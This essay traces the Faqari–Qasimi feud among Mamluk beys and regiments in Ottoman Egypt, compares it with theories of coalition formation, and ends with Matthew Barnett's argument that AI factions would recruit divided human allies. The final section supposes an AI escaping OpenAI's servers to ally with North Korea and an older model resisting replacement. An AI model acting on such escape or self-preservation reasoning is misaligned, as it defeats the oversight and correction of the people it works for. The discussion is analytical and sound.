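Raymond (1966), in *Une «révolution» au Caire sous les Mamelouks, la crise de 1123/1711*, puts the word "revolution" in quotation marks, which is apt because neither side tried to abolish the system of tax farms and offices that supported it. The historian Afaf Lutfi al-Sayyid Marsot, whom Executed Today also quotes, calls the war "to all intents and purposes, a civil war among the elite". That describes the stakes well, though ordinary soldiers and tribesmen did much of the fighting.

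The governors had already been weak for decades when Ifranj Ahmed died, and beys still sought their orders in the 1720s, as Dhu'l-Faqar Bey did against the Zayidiyya. The same website's claim that his death ended real Ottoman authority in Egypt is therefore too strong.

The effect on the Janissaries is harder to judge. Hathaway writes that they came out of their long struggle with the Azeban stronger than ever, even though most of them had fought on the losing side. This is probably because Ifranj Ahmed's party lost, but the regiment kept its links to the customs and the coffee trade. Senior officers who had opposed him recovered their positions and could use those links. Hasan al-Qazdagli, who had gone over to the Azeban, was *kahya* of the Janissaries by 1714.

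Some of the defectors kept some influence in the other regiment, the Azeban, and in 1716 Hasan's followers shared in its leadership. The Gedik officers held the top posts in the Janissaries, and the Qazdaglis accepted a junior place beside them for more than a decade.

That arrangement ended after Uthman al-Qazdagli gained control of the regiment in 1729. He destroyed the Gedik household and killed Şerif Mustafa, one of the eight who had led the opposition to Ifranj Ahmed. The senior officers had united against a barracks commander, and once that danger passed, they went back to competing for the same posts. The victorious beys divided even sooner, when the households of Abu Shanab and Ivaz turned on each other.

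### Who recruited whom

The two sides in 1711 were made up as follows:

| Type of participant | With Ifranj Ahmed | Against him |
|---|---|---|
| Janissaries | The majority | About 600 defectors and their officers, including the Qazdaglis and Gediks |
| Azeban | Few, if any | Almost all |
| The other five regiments | Some soldiers | Almost all |
| Beys | Most of the Faqaris | The Qasimis and the Faqari Qaytas Bey |
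| Ottoman governor | On this side | |
| Governor of Upper Egypt | A Faqari, with Bedouin reinforcements | |
| Tribes of Upper Egypt | The Hawwara | A rival chief at Akhmim |
| Leaders killed | Ifranj Ahmed and several Faqaris | Ivaz Bey |

Beys, soldiers and tribesmen fought on both sides. A bey's faction or a soldier's regiment usually indicated which side he took, but there were important exceptions. Qaytas Bey, a Faqari, sided with the Qasimis, and the Qazdaglis brought several hundred Janissaries to the Azeban. In both cases, a quarrel within the faction or regiment mattered more than loyalty to it.

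The order of events suggests that the regimental quarrel drew in the beys. The Janissaries had split by March 1710, and the main fighting came in 1711. The dispute over the barracks commander and the Azeban's resentment both began inside the garrison. When the beys joined in, the two sides already had leaders, barracks and a reason to fight.

The beys' rivalry may instead have turned a quarrel between regiments into a civil war. Ibrahim Bey had helped a barracks commander take over the Janissaries twenty years earlier, so the Faqari beys already knew how useful such an ally could be. The contest for Upper Egypt also had its own causes and might have led to fighting even if Ifranj Ahmed had never held his post. Without the beys and their Bedouin allies, the Janissaries and the Azeban might have settled their quarrel with a few more expulsions.

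But the beys could not raise a regiment on command. Only 31 of the 302 Janissary followers in the register of 1675–77 belonged to beys, and only 13 of the 736 in that of 1737–38. The real numbers may have been higher, since Hathaway notes that beys could have kept their men off the campaign lists. Even so, most soldiers who had a patron had an officer as their patron, so a bey who wanted their help had to deal with those officers or with a barracks commander who could defy them.

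The soldiers could also refuse a bey's plans. In 1739, after the Faqaris had won the feud, Uthman Bey, then the most powerful bey, planned to promote an Azeban officer named Ridvan to bey. The enlisted men told him they would kill Ridvan if he did, and he made Ridvan their *kahya* instead.

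## Changes of side and the end of the feud

The Qasimis won the war of 1711, and within a few years they were fighting each other. Ivaz Bey had died in the war, and Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab died in 1718. Ivaz's son Ismail Bey took over his father's household, Abu Shanab's Circassian mamluk Çerkes Mehmed Bey took over the other, and both men wanted to lead the faction.

### Two Qasimi heirs

Çerkes Mehmed was away commanding Egypt's troops in the sultan's war against the Habsburgs when his master died. Gezer (2023), in *Kahire’den Viyana’ya Firar* ("Escape from Cairo to Vienna"), follows his later career through Ottoman and Austrian archives. He came home, lost the contest with Ismail and went into exile in Cyprus, where the authorities imprisoned him in the fortress of Nicosia. The government in Istanbul regarded the quarrel as sedition and ordered his execution in the summer of 1719. He escaped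 before the order was carried out and hid in Cairo until he was pardoned. According to the French consul there, he got his property back by promising the sultan half a million silver coins a year.

He still had to get rid of Ismail, so he turned to a member of the other faction, Dhu'l-Faqar Bey, a Faqari who had begun as a client of the Bilifya household. Dhu'l-Faqar had long quarrelled with Ismail over the revenues of a village in Upper Egypt. Hathaway reports that in 1712 an Azeban officer got the two men to agree that Dhu'l-Faqar would receive half the money for as long as the officer lived. The officer died soon afterwards, so Dhu'l-Faqar may have had his own reasons for wanting Ismail dead.

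The allies murdered Ismail. Hathaway names Dhu'l-Faqar as the assassin, while Gezer gives the main role to Çerkes Mehmed, who also had the support of the governor and of soldiers in Egypt. In both accounts, a Qasimi and a Faqari worked together to kill the leading Qasimi. Anyone predicting conflicts from faction names would have been wrong about the most important killing of the decade. The households were a better guide, since Ismail and Çerkes Mehmed had inherited separate followings and needed the same offices to reward their men.

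Some of Ismail's followers never forgave Çerkes Mehmed. One of them was Yusuf Bey, from the Sharaybi family of coffee and spice merchants. He later marched against Çerkes Mehmed under Dhu'l-Faqar, although Dhu'l-Faqar had helped kill Ismail.

### The old feud returns

With Ismail dead, Çerkes Mehmed was the most powerful man in Egypt. In July 1725, by al-Jabarti's account, he forced the governor out and then made his own men beys. That October the Habsburg envoy in Istanbul, Joseph von Dirling, reported that Çerkes Mehmed was trying to win the other beys over to a plan to keep Ottoman governors out of Cairo for good. Under the plan, the beys would rule Egypt jointly, and the sultan would receive his usual taxes and leave the province alone.

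This was the closest the beys came during the feud to acting as a class against the sultan's government. Dirling was writing from Istanbul, where people had reason to exaggerate a rebel's ambitions, but Çerkes Mehmed had just removed a governor. The plan depended on the other beys trusting him to share power, but he had recently helped murder his chief rival. Dhu'l-Faqar could gain more by siding with Istanbul.

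Istanbul sentenced Çerkes Mehmed to death the same month. Around then it also sent a series of orders requiring that Egypt's key offices be divided between Faqaris and Qasimis. These orders are direct evidence of the policy of balance that Hathaway could only infer for earlier decades, but by then the split among the Qasimis had already upset the balance.

A new governor assigned Dhu'l-Faqar to carry out the sentence, and in February 1726 a force of 1,500 men from all seven regiments marched in his support. Çerkes Mehmed escaped with four other beys. He went to Tripoli and then to Algiers, whose council took up his cause and made his pardon a condition of peace with the Habsburgs. At the end of 1726 Istanbul agreed to spare his life but would not let him return to Egypt.

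In the autumn of 1727 Çerkes Mehmed sailed to Trieste to ask the Habsburg emperor for protection. The ruler of Tripoli wrote to Prince Eugene, who presided over the emperor's war council, and offered him 30,000 gold pieces on Çerkes Mehmed's behalf. The prince advised the emperor that sheltering a rebel would break the treaty with the sultan. Çerkes Mehmed went to Vienna anyway in March 1728, and the war council expelled him. He had looked for allies much farther away than the Bedouin, but the strongest of them, the Habsburgs, valued peace with the sultan more than anything he could offer.

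Çerkes Mehmed was back in Tripoli by August 1728 and later returned to Egypt, where Bedouin allies fought for him. Dhu'l-Faqar defeated him, and he fled again. Both men died in the first half of 1730. Assassins killed Dhu'l-Faqar, and the Faqaris killed or scattered so many Qasimis that the faction never recovered. The Habsburg envoy reported that the grand vizier was happy beyond description at the two deaths. Istanbul had used Dhu'l-Faqar to bring down Çerkes Mehmed, but Gezer finds that it had become nearly as anxious about Dhu'l-Faqar.

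In the last years of the feud, a Faqari leader and a Qasimi leader were fighting each other again. They had made their pact for one purpose, and it gave neither man's followers a reason to trust the other's. The pact probably helped the Faqaris more, because Çerkes Mehmed immediately became leader of the Qasimis but the murder left them divided.

### Uthman al-Qazdagli and his fellow Janissaries

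Uthman al-Qazdagli, who belonged to a Faqari household, was one of the officers who marched against Çerkes Mehmed in 1726. His side won, but after the battle he prevented the execution of several of Çerkes Mehmed's supporters, including three Janissary officers who were only put under house arrest. The relatives Çerkes Mehmed had brought to Cairo, presumably from his Circassian homeland, went to live on their land in the country.

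Dhu'l-Faqar was furious and accused Uthman of betraying the Faqaris. In the chronicles, he asks Uthman whether he is not a Faqari, and then whether he is not a Qazdagli. He wanted Mehmed al-Daudli, one of the three officers, killed, but he feared Uthman's power and settled for exiling Mehmed to Arabia.

Mehmed al-Daudli had to make Uthman the agent for his household's lands in return for mercy, which gave Uthman control of a rival's property. In 1732, once Dhu'l-Faqar was dead, Uthman brought Mehmed home and restored him to his place in the regiment. Hathaway concludes that Uthman put his regiment before his faction and profited from the choice. Because he profited, it is hard to say how much he acted out of loyalty. He was already building a following inside the Janissaries, and an officer from the losing side was more useful to him alive and grateful than dead. He showed no such mercy to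 the Gedik officers, who were also Janissaries.

In asking his two questions, Dhu'l-Faqar assumed that an officer had obligations to both his faction and his household. Uthman also belonged to a regiment, and these ties could conflict. In 1726 his faction determined whom he marched against, but not what he did with the prisoners. A division between groups can be quite a good predictor of the sides in a battle and still be a poor predictor of how the winners will treat the losers.

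### Rivals inside the winning side

After 1730 the Faqaris split into two groups. One gathered around the Qazdaglis and their regiment, and the other was Dhu'l-Faqar's household, now led by his mamluk Uthman Bey. Anyone who fell out with the head of one group had little choice but to join the other, so, as Hathaway observes, the two groups had all but replaced the old factions.

A massacre in 1736 showed how confused the sides had become. The governor apparently wanted to seize the revenues of the men who jointly controlled the regiments and the great offices. Attackers tried to kill thirteen of these men at a gathering in the treasurer's house, and ten died, including Uthman al-Qazdagli. The host was a Faqari from the old Bilifya party. Surviving Qasimis were also in the plot, including Ivaz Bey's son-in-law, who did some of the killing. Some surely wanted revenge for 1730, but they took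 it with the help of a Faqari and the sultan's governor. Within about two years, Uthman Bey and three other men held the vacant positions.

The Qazdaglis were divided. One of their officers, Abdullah, allied himself with Uthman Bey against the household's rising leader, Ibrahim al-Qazdagli. In 1743 Ibrahim wanted to send his own man to govern Farshut, Humam's district in Upper Egypt, and Uthman Bey forbade it. Ridvan, the head of the Azeban, rode to Uthman Bey's house with a hundred mercenaries to support Ibrahim, even though he owed his post to Uthman Bey. According to al-Damurdashi, Uthman Bey hit Ridvan with a palm-leaf fan and knocked off his headgear. Ibrahim then attacked and drove Uthman Bey out of Egypt.

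Before Uthman Bey left, he advised Abdullah to give himself up to Ibrahim, because both were Qazdaglis and should not be cut off from each other. Ibrahim received Abdullah politely and soon obtained an order exiling him. Abdullah fled and died at Jaffa.

Ibrahim's lasting achievement was to bring regimental officers and beys together in one household. In 1711 beys and officers had needed each other as partners, and the factions had linked many of them. By the late 1740s, killings and exile had removed most of the other leading beys, and Ibrahim filled the gaps with his own clients. One became governor of Jirja, and others later commanded the pilgrimage. Ibrahim already controlled the Janissaries and had a large share of the coffee trade. He no longer needed a faction because his own household could supply what a faction would have brought him.

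Ibrahim did keep one partner, Ridvan, and the two ran Egypt together from 1748. When Ibrahim made some of his men beys, Ridvan made the same number of his. Al-Damurdashi writes that Ridvan also received a third of what Ibrahim took in from spices and extortion. Both men had risen through households friendly to the Faqaris, so this was a private agreement between two patrons that did not involve the old rivalry, and it did not outlive them. When Ibrahim died in 1754, Abd al-Rahman, Hasan al-Qazdagli's son, led Ibrahim's followers against Ridvan and chased him into Upper Egypt, where he died slowly of a gunshot wound in the shin.

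Hathaway applies Roy Mottahedeh's term "negative loyalty", meaning loyalty to a group out of fear of its rival, to the Faqaris and the Qasimis. If she is right, the Faqaris lost much of what held them together when they destroyed the Qasimis. That fits the years after 1730, but it cannot fully explain the splits, because the Qasimis split after 1711 while plenty of Faqaris were still dangerous. The Faqaris had also quarrelled among themselves in the 1690s, when they held both great offices. The dominant side seems to have split whether or not its rival still existed, probably because it had more to share out. Still, Qaytas Bey deserted the Faqaris before they had won anything in 1711, and the chroniclers may have paid more attention to quarrels among the powerful.

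### Ali Bey and the last Qasimis

The faction names remained in use long after this. In the 1760s, about 140 years after Qasim Bey's heyday, a bey named Salih still had the surname al-Qasimi. Ali Bey al-Kabir, a former mamluk of Ibrahim al-Qazdagli, treated Salih and his comrades as enemies to be removed.

One of these comrades was Sulayman Agha, an old Qasimi officer who had served the same master as Salih. He had also married into the leading Faqari household, the Qazdaglis, and was the stepfather of Abd al-Rahman al-Qazdagli. When the head of the household died while setting out on the pilgrimage in 1739, Sulayman took charge of the keys and the list of the dead man's goods, and helped secure the inheritance for his stepson. Ali Bey exiled him to the Delta anyway in 1766, along with all the other mamluks of Salih's master.

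After his rivals drove him out of Cairo, Ali Bey allied with the Qasimi Salih in Upper Egypt in 1767, with Humam as go-between. Ali Bey and Salih took the capital that autumn. The following year Ali Bey had Salih murdered and broke up his household. Much as Dhu'l-Faqar had done with Çerkes Mehmed, he turned on an ally from the other side once their common enemies were gone.

The factional motive is easy to overstate here. Ali Bey also exiled Abd al-Rahman in 1765, and his party killed Husayn Bey Kishkish, who like Ali Bey had risen in Ibrahim al-Qazdagli's household. He was removing every possible rival and would have turned on the Qasimis sooner or later. Sulayman and Salih had also been mamluks of the same master, and that tie could have condemned Sulayman even if nobody had remembered the feud. The old factional division seems to have lasted because households preserved it. In the 1760s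 it still helped to mark a man as an enemy, though it no longer divided Egypt in two.

### Who gained from the feud

The sultan's government outlasted every leader it feared, but it gained little and did not get control of the province. The massacre of 1736 removed one group of powerful men, and the next group was no easier to govern. Uthman Bey failed to send either the annual tribute or the grain for the holy cities. Ibrahim al-Qazdagli, the eventual winner, did send the tribute, which may be one reason the government tolerated him even after he threw out a governor in 1748.

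The merchants backed the winning side in the 1720s. Qasim al-Sharaybi led Cairo's spice merchants in paying for one of Dhu'l-Faqar's expeditions against Çerkes Mehmed. Qasim's branch of the family dominated the leadership of the overseas merchants and stayed close to Uthman al-Qazdagli, but its trade depended on the officers' protection. The Bedouin chiefs fared worse, since the Qazdaglis broke the strongest of them after the feud.

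A few outsiders became powerful by joining the soldiers. Yusuf al-Sharaybi became a bey. An orphaned peasant named Salih grew rich in the household of an Azeban officer, and the household he founded was still important enough in 1770 to oppose Ali Bey. But their success did not give merchants or peasants as a group any share in the government.

The men who gained most were armed followers who displaced their own patrons. Mustafa al-Qazdagli began as Hasan Agha Bilifya's bodyguard, but by the 1730s the Bilifyas were junior partners of his household. Within a generation of Ibrahim's death, the beys who had risen from his household were giving orders to the Janissary officers.

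## When the strong take weak allies: theories of coalition

Ali Bey al-Kabir had his ally Salih Bey murdered the year after they took Cairo together. Political scientists and economists have studied such alliances in parliaments, juntas and civil wars, asking when a strong party gains by taking on a weak partner and why the weak partner would agree if the strong one can turn on it later.

### The smallest coalition that can win

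An ally adds strength to a coalition but expects a share of the winnings. The American political scientist William Riker built a theory on this trade-off in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Damiani (2026) examines his argument in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*. Riker assumed that one side can gain only what the other loses, and that the players want to win, know everything relevant about the situation, and can pay one another for support. He concluded that under these conditions only minimum winning coalitions, those just large enough to win, will form.

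The winners in such a contest take their gains from the losers. Each unnecessary member of a coalition takes a share of those gains and leaves one fewer loser to take from. A coalition of everybody wins nothing because there are no losers. The leaders of a coalition that is larger than it needs to be therefore have a reason to push some members out.

Riker looked for this pattern in American history. After the War of 1812, the Federalist Party virtually disappeared, and nearly every politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, almost everyone claimed to support him. Jackson expelled some of these supporters and picked fights with others. Riker interpreted this as an effort to shrink a nearly worthless coalition to a useful size.

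Under this theory, a small party can be very valuable to a larger one. Riker imagined an assembly of 101 people in which 51 make a majority. Two loyal blocs have 48 members each, and the other five belong to neither. Each bloc needs three of those five, so the five can demand a lot in return for their support although they make up only about a twentieth of the assembly. Because neither bloc knows what the five will decide, Riker thought the richer bloc should make offers to four or five of them to be safe. He inferred that leaders build larger coalitions when they know less.

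Damiani points out that Riker did not show why the richer bloc should not simply offer more money to three people. The allowance for ignorance also makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can always blame poor information when a coalition turns out larger than necessary.

Specialists were divided about the book from the start. Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, advised Princeton University Press to reject the manuscript because he found its account of game theory full of errors. Yale published it on the advice of Martin Shubik, a more sympathetic reader. According to Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, Robert Butterworth later attacked the principle, Kenneth Shepsle answered him, and Richard McKelvey worked out a formal proof that remained largely unpublished. Even without a general proof, it is plausible that surplus allies are a burden. A larger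 difficulty is that members may not be able to trust a coalition just big enough to win.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, Christia (2012) applies Riker's idea to wars with several armed groups, chiefly in Afghanistan and Bosnia. Each group wants an alliance large enough to win but small enough to leave it a good share of power afterwards. She adds that the groups face a commitment problem, because the strongest partner may promise to share power after the war but nobody will be able to enforce the promise.

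A weak partner therefore has reason to fear its own side's victory. It may change sides when its alliance is about to win, because a longer war is less dangerous than a peace in which a former ally can destroy it. In her chapter *A Theory of Warring Group Alliances and Fractionalization in Multiparty Civil Wars* (2012), Christia argues that an ally's good reputation offers little reassurance, because the ally may have kept its promises only because it was not yet strong enough to break them.

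She expects groups to change sides most often when they are about equally strong, since a small gain or loss can then alter everyone's best choice. Where a government is much stronger than all the rebels, one group's defection makes little difference, and alliances should be steadier.

A later statistical study, *Who Joins and Who Fights?* (2020), supports part of this argument. It found that armed groups were more likely to cooperate when they were similar in strength and not too strong combined. Both conditions make sense if partners fear one another, since an equal is harder to betray and an alliance far from victory has no spoils to fight over yet. But the result also suggests that a strong group will not usually pick the weakest partner it can find. The study notes that rebels rarely formalize their coalitions, so two groups that attack a common enemy may not have agreed to anything.

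In *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (2007, journal version 2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin work out what happens if everyone foresees these betrayals. They describe a society where no institution can enforce political bargains. Each person has a fixed amount of power, and a group with more than a set fraction of the total, such as half, can expel everyone else. Those expelled lose everything and cannot return. Those who remain divide the spoils, and each would rather share them with weaker partners.

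After an expulsion, the same rule applies to the survivors. Some of them may have enough power to expel the rest, so a person invited to join a winning group must consider whether he would survive the next round. A group can rule only if it is strong enough to expel everyone outside it and contains no smaller group that could expel its other members and then hold together. If several groups meet these conditions, the one with the least total power rules. If no group short of the whole meets them, everybody stays.

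### The model in numbers

Suppose everyone's power adds up to 100, and a group needs more than half of the remaining power to expel the others. One man alone is always a stable group. Two men are stable only if they are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger has more than half of their joint power and can expel the other. These two facts are enough to work out most small cases. Below, each man goes by the number that measures his power.

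If three men hold 48, 47 and 5 units of power, none has a majority, so none can rule alone. The two strong men could easily expel the weakest, but the strongest would then hold more than half of the remaining 95 units and could expel the second. The second man therefore refuses, which keeps the weakest safe. The weakest man also refuses to join either strong man against the other, because whichever one he helped could then expel him, so all three survive.

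If the three men's power is 55, 40 and 5, the strongest already has a majority, so he expels the other two and rules alone. The weak man has as much power as before, but he is no longer useful to the man with 40, because together they have only 45.

If four men have power of 30, 28, 27 and 15, nobody can rule alone, and every pair would break up. Any three of them have a majority, and each group of three is stable because its strongest member has less power than the other two combined. The group with the least power is 28, 27 and 15, with a total of 70, so the strongest man is left out. If the three divide the spoils in proportion to their power, the weakest man gets about 21 percent instead of the 15 percent he would get if all four stayed. The strongest man could promise him a better deal, but he could not make the promise credible.

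This case gives the model's clearest reason for choosing a weak ally. The men with 28 and 27 already have a majority together, but they cannot trust each other without a third man. The man with 30 or the man with 15 could fill that role, and the man with 15 would take a smaller share.

An exact tie changes the result. With 49, 49 and 2, the two strong men can expel the third and still be safe from each other, because neither has more than half of what is left. The main theorem excludes such ties, but the case shows that the weak man's safety depended on a small inequality between the strong ones.

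The table compares the smallest majority in each case with the group that survives in the model.

| Power of each man | Smallest majority | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 47, 5 | 47 and 5 | All three |
| 55, 40, 5 | 55 alone | 55 alone |
| 30, 28, 27, 15 | 28 and 27 | 28, 27 and 15 |
| 49, 49, 2 | One 49 and the 2 | Both 49s |

The two columns agree only when one man can rule alone. Otherwise, the smallest majority is a pair in which one partner could expel the other. Riker's rule gives the smallest group that can win once, while the model gives a group that can stay together after winning.

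Voting power is also a poor guide to survival. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's index considers every order in which people could join a coalition one at a time, and counts how often each person turns a minority into a majority. With 49, 49 and 2, any two people make a majority, so the second to join is always decisive and each man has a third of the voting power. Yet the man with 2 does not survive in the model. With 30, 28, 27 and 15, the man with 15 is never decisive, because any two of the others already have a majority and he cannot form one with just one of them. He has no voting power, yet he survives, while the man with 30, who has a third of it, does not. The index measures who is needed to win a vote, and the man with 15 is needed only afterwards, to stop the man with 28 from expelling the man with 27.

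Gaining strength can even be dangerous. Suppose the man with 28 points takes three from the man with 15, so that the four men have 30, 31, 27 and 12. The stable group with the least power now consists of the men with 30, 27 and 12, which excludes the man who gained the three points.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin conclude in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. This follows directly from the fear that two unequal partners have of each other. Three people are not always safe together, however, as the case of 55, 40 and 5 shows.

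### When the weak partner is no longer safe

The weak man's protection depends on a slight advantage being decisive. Suppose a group needs more than two thirds of the power to expel the rest, instead of more than half. If three men have power of 48, 47 and 5, the two strong men can still expel the weak one, but neither can expel the other, so they no longer need him and can divide his share. The same could happen in a war where the defender has such an advantage that two nearly equal sides cannot destroy each other.

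He also needs some strength. If four men have power of 40, 33, 25 and 2, the three strongest form a stable group without the fourth, while any group of three that includes the weakest is unstable. Nobody has a reason to protect the weakest man because he is too weak to protect anyone else. Among three men, the weakest matters only if his power is greater than the gap between the other two.

A partner's strength can also change after the bargain, if it grows richer, loses an army or gains an outside backer. People often disagree about who is stronger until they fight. The model leaves out both of these problems, along with the chance that an exile will return with new allies. Its results are therefore most useful over short periods when everyone has a fairly good idea of everyone else's strength.

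Rulers can also choose their partners with later betrayals in mind. In their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) include palace coups and the collapse of a ruler's own coalition among the threats to a dictatorship, and use such dangers to explain why dictators appoint loyalists to posts that call for competence. A ruler may accept a less competent man who is less likely to replace him.

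### Allies with a different kind of strength

A bey and a tribe had different kinds of power, as do a national army and a village faction. Measuring power as a single quantity leaves out this difference. Kalyvas (2003), in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"*, gives a better account of such partners by describing their alliance as an exchange. The outsider supplies enough force to beat a local rival, and the local party supplies recruits, information and control of the place.

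The two allies may have different enemies in mind. During the Japanese occupation of the Philippines, guerrillas on the island of Leyte recruited from the faction that had lost the last local election, because the winners were serving the Japanese. In Iloilo, on another island, the assassinations of eight prominent men in 1942 all grew out of earlier contests for municipal office. People there spoke of resistance and collaboration, but they were often fighting neighbours they had opposed for years.

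The weak partner can manipulate the strong one. Local factions in Afghanistan accused each other of belonging to the Taliban or al-Qaeda so that the United States would bomb their rivals. In 1807, French troops in Calabria, in southern Italy, found that local volunteers were using the war to pursue family feuds. The French had far more power, but the volunteers knew who lived where. Several times, townspeople asked for permission to execute prisoners from a rival family or town.

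Such an ally can also bring the outsider new enemies. In Peru's Canipaco valley, the Shining Path, a communist rebel group, had good relations with the population until it took one community's side in a land dispute that had little to do with its revolution. The neighbouring communities on the other side turned against the rebels, captured two of them and handed them to the authorities. The rebels then killed thirteen peasant leaders.

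Kalyvas thinks the losers in local disputes are usually the first to call in outsiders, since they have more to gain from upsetting the existing order. He also expects weak, poorly organised central powers to rely more on local allies, and those with generous foreign support to need them less. These are hypotheses, and he acknowledges that he relied on many separate cases because nobody had systematic data on local feuds.

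He thinks civil war involves more than private quarrels. In the Guatemalan town of San Pedro, people had competed over religion and politics for decades without killing each other. Murders began after the army recruited local agents and gave them exceptional power. The old quarrels influenced who became a victim, but had not been enough to cause the violence.

### Shared identity as a reason and as an excuse

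Armed groups often explain an alliance by pointing to a common religion, language or enemy. Christia thinks leaders usually choose an ally for reasons of power and then look for something the two groups share. When the alliance changes, they find a new justification. In the wars she examined, alliances shifted about once every three years on average, and 46 percent of the original parties in each war split internally. Religion and language changed far too slowly to explain these shifts and splits.

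MIT News' *How civil wars evolve* describes one such alliance in Afghanistan. An Uzbek commander named Malik allied with two other ethnic groups, drove back the Taliban and eventually regained the northern provinces. An observer could not have predicted from ethnic identity that these groups would fight on the same side.

Even with one change every three years, alliances held for long periods. Something other than the balance of power may have helped hold them together, even if it could not prevent an eventual break. Christia thinks identity matters more inside armed groups, where people trust one another more and leaders can punish desertion. She expects such groups to split mainly after defeats, when some members suffer more than others and their leaders doubt that the group will survive.

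*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013) collects three reviews of Christia's book and her reply. Zachariah Mampilly objected that followers do not accept every story their leaders tell them. When a commander from eastern Sri Lanka broke with the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, and accepted help from the government, many eastern Tamils refused to follow him. Christia replied that such refusals do not disprove her account of when leaders change sides. That is a fair answer about leaders, but a leader who loses half his men when he changes sides brings his new partner much less than he promised.

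Costantino Pischedda, another reviewer, pointed out that a coalition barely large enough to win takes longer to do so and can lose its advantage if one member defects. A group concerned about the losses and risks of war might therefore prefer a larger coalition. Christia answered that a weak group must also consider the danger of winning beside a partner who may destroy it. This explains why a weak partner might leave, but the strong one still has reason to keep some spare allies.

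Pischedda also found many weak rebel groups that fought each other while also fighting a much stronger government. The main Algerian independence movement destroyed its rival in the 1950s even though France had some 400,000 troops in the country. In Bosnia, Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 even though the Serbs were stronger than either. Christia attributed the Bosnian fighting to the balance of power in particular regions and said her theory concerned probabilities. But if an analyst can choose after the event whether to use the national or the regional balance, almost any alliance can seem to fit the theory.

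Paul Staniland, the third reviewer, noted that some enemies never became allies. For example, the communist Partisans in wartime Yugoslavia never joined the fascist Ustashe. So the balance of power may explain many choices among acceptable partners, but groups may still rule out some partners regardless of it.

### How the theories fit Cairo

Riker's assumption of a fixed prize fits Cairo fairly well, because only one bey could command the pilgrimage and only one could govern Jirja. It helps to explain why the Qasimis split after their victory in 1711 and the Faqaris after theirs in 1730. Christia's theory fits less well, since she expects groups to split when they lose and unite when they win. The coalition of 1711 is harder to judge, because it looks larger than necessary but did not win quickly.

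The model of expulsions captures the danger of Çerkes Mehmed's pact with Dhu'l-Faqar in the 1720s. Ismail Bey's death left them facing each other, as the weaker man should have foreseen. Perhaps each believed he was stronger or soon would be. Ibrahim al-Qazdagli and Ridvan, however, ruled together for six years. Their matching promotions of beys resemble the case of two equal men, but they did not share all their income equally. Their partnership therefore seems to have lasted without full equality.

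Promises in Cairo could sometimes be relied on. The officer who arranged Dhu'l-Faqar's bargain with Ismail over village revenues also guaranteed it, though only for as long as he lived. The sultan could also reward or condemn a man, although the theories assume that nobody stands above the parties. But the sultan was a poor guarantor, since he had his own reasons to fear whoever won.

Kalyvas comes closest to explaining the alliances with tribes and governors. Giving a governor's order a value of 5 and a tribe's horsemen a value of 10 would make little sense, because the order was useful mainly to someone who already had men to carry it out. The Janissaries who went over to the Azeban also fit his expectation that the losing side in a local conflict will be the first to look for outside help.

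None of the theories explains very well why the Zayidiyya stayed with Abu Shanab's household even in a losing war. Christia would expect a tribe to look for a safer patron. The Zayidiyya may have had no other offer, or they may have trusted a familiar household more than a stronger but unfamiliar one.

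## The argument that AI factions would take human allies

The theories of coalition don't require the parties to be human. A party needs aims of its own, some power, and enough foresight to guess what the others will do. AI systems with all three might also fight one another and look for outside help. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, predicted in an online exchange with a critic that future conflicts would more likely set AI against AI, "with humans split between these groups", than AI against humanity.

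His prediction depends on four premises:

1. AI systems will have differing aims.
2. Some of these systems will come into serious conflict.
3. People will have something that the rivals need.
4. People will be divided enough for the rivals to recruit some of them.

If all four conditions hold, the main conflicts will be between mixed camps of AIs and people. If the AIs had the same aims, they might form a single camp, and if they settled their quarrels peacefully, they would have no war to recruit people for. If people had nothing to offer, they would be bystanders, and if they stuck together, they would form their own side.

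### Barnett and his critic

The critic agreed with much of this. An AI that escaped its developer's control would probably look for human partners, and the people opposing it would use AI systems of their own, so there would be AIs and people on both sides. But the critic suspected that the defenders' AIs would be misaligned too and might not care much which side won.

Barnett replied that in such a war it would make little sense to treat misalignment as the main problem. The AIs would just be more agents with differing values, as people are. The critic gave the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies with North Korea, and argued that this would not have happened if OpenAI had known how to give the AI the aims it intended. Barnett answered that an AI loyal to North Korea is aligned with North Korea, and that the North Koreans would have the same complaint about an AI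 loyal to the United States. In his view, wars come mostly from the breakdown of institutions that keep the peace, and parties with very different values can live under the same laws.

The two were partly answering different questions, since the critic was explaining how a war might start and Barnett was describing who would be on each side. The civil war of 1711 started with a quarrel over who should run the Janissaries, but the Hawwara fought for reasons that had little to do with it. Misalignment could likewise cause a war that was not between AIs and people. The critic has the better case on the definition of misalignment. The escaped AI does not have the aims its developer intended, so it is misaligned whichever country it joins.

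Barnett clarified that he expected AIs to have quarrels of their own in which people would take sides, not merely to join today's human conflicts. The remaining disagreement, as the critic described it, was over whether people might act as a cartel and refuse to work for any hostile AI, or whether different groups might ally with different AIs. The critic thought existing human conflicts made a complete cartel much less likely.

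In other comments, Barnett is willing to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with children who do not share all their parents' values. He also predicts that people and AIs will coexist peacefully. His claim about mixed camps is about who would fight whom if that peace failed.

### Would AI systems have different aims?

Competing AI companies may end up with much the same designs and training methods, just as most fighter planes in the First World War were biplanes and most in the Second were metal monoplanes, whichever country built them. Many of the AIs in use could also be copies of a few models. If the training goes wrong, it might go wrong in the same way each time and leave many systems with the same unintended aim.

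But AIs with similar aims can also be rivals. Two AIs that each want to be in charge are rivals, like two beys who both want the pilgrimage command, whereas two that both want the world to contain as many paper clips as possible should each be content to let the other make them. So the argument depends on the AIs having aims that conflict, whether or not those aims are different in kind.

Developers also replace their systems often. A new version might have slightly different aims from the old one, which would then have a reason to resist being replaced. Training methods also differ, and a system trained to predict text may turn out very differently from one trained by trial and error to make money. Even the Manhattan Project developed two atomic bomb designs at once because nobody was sure which would work, and the United States used both.

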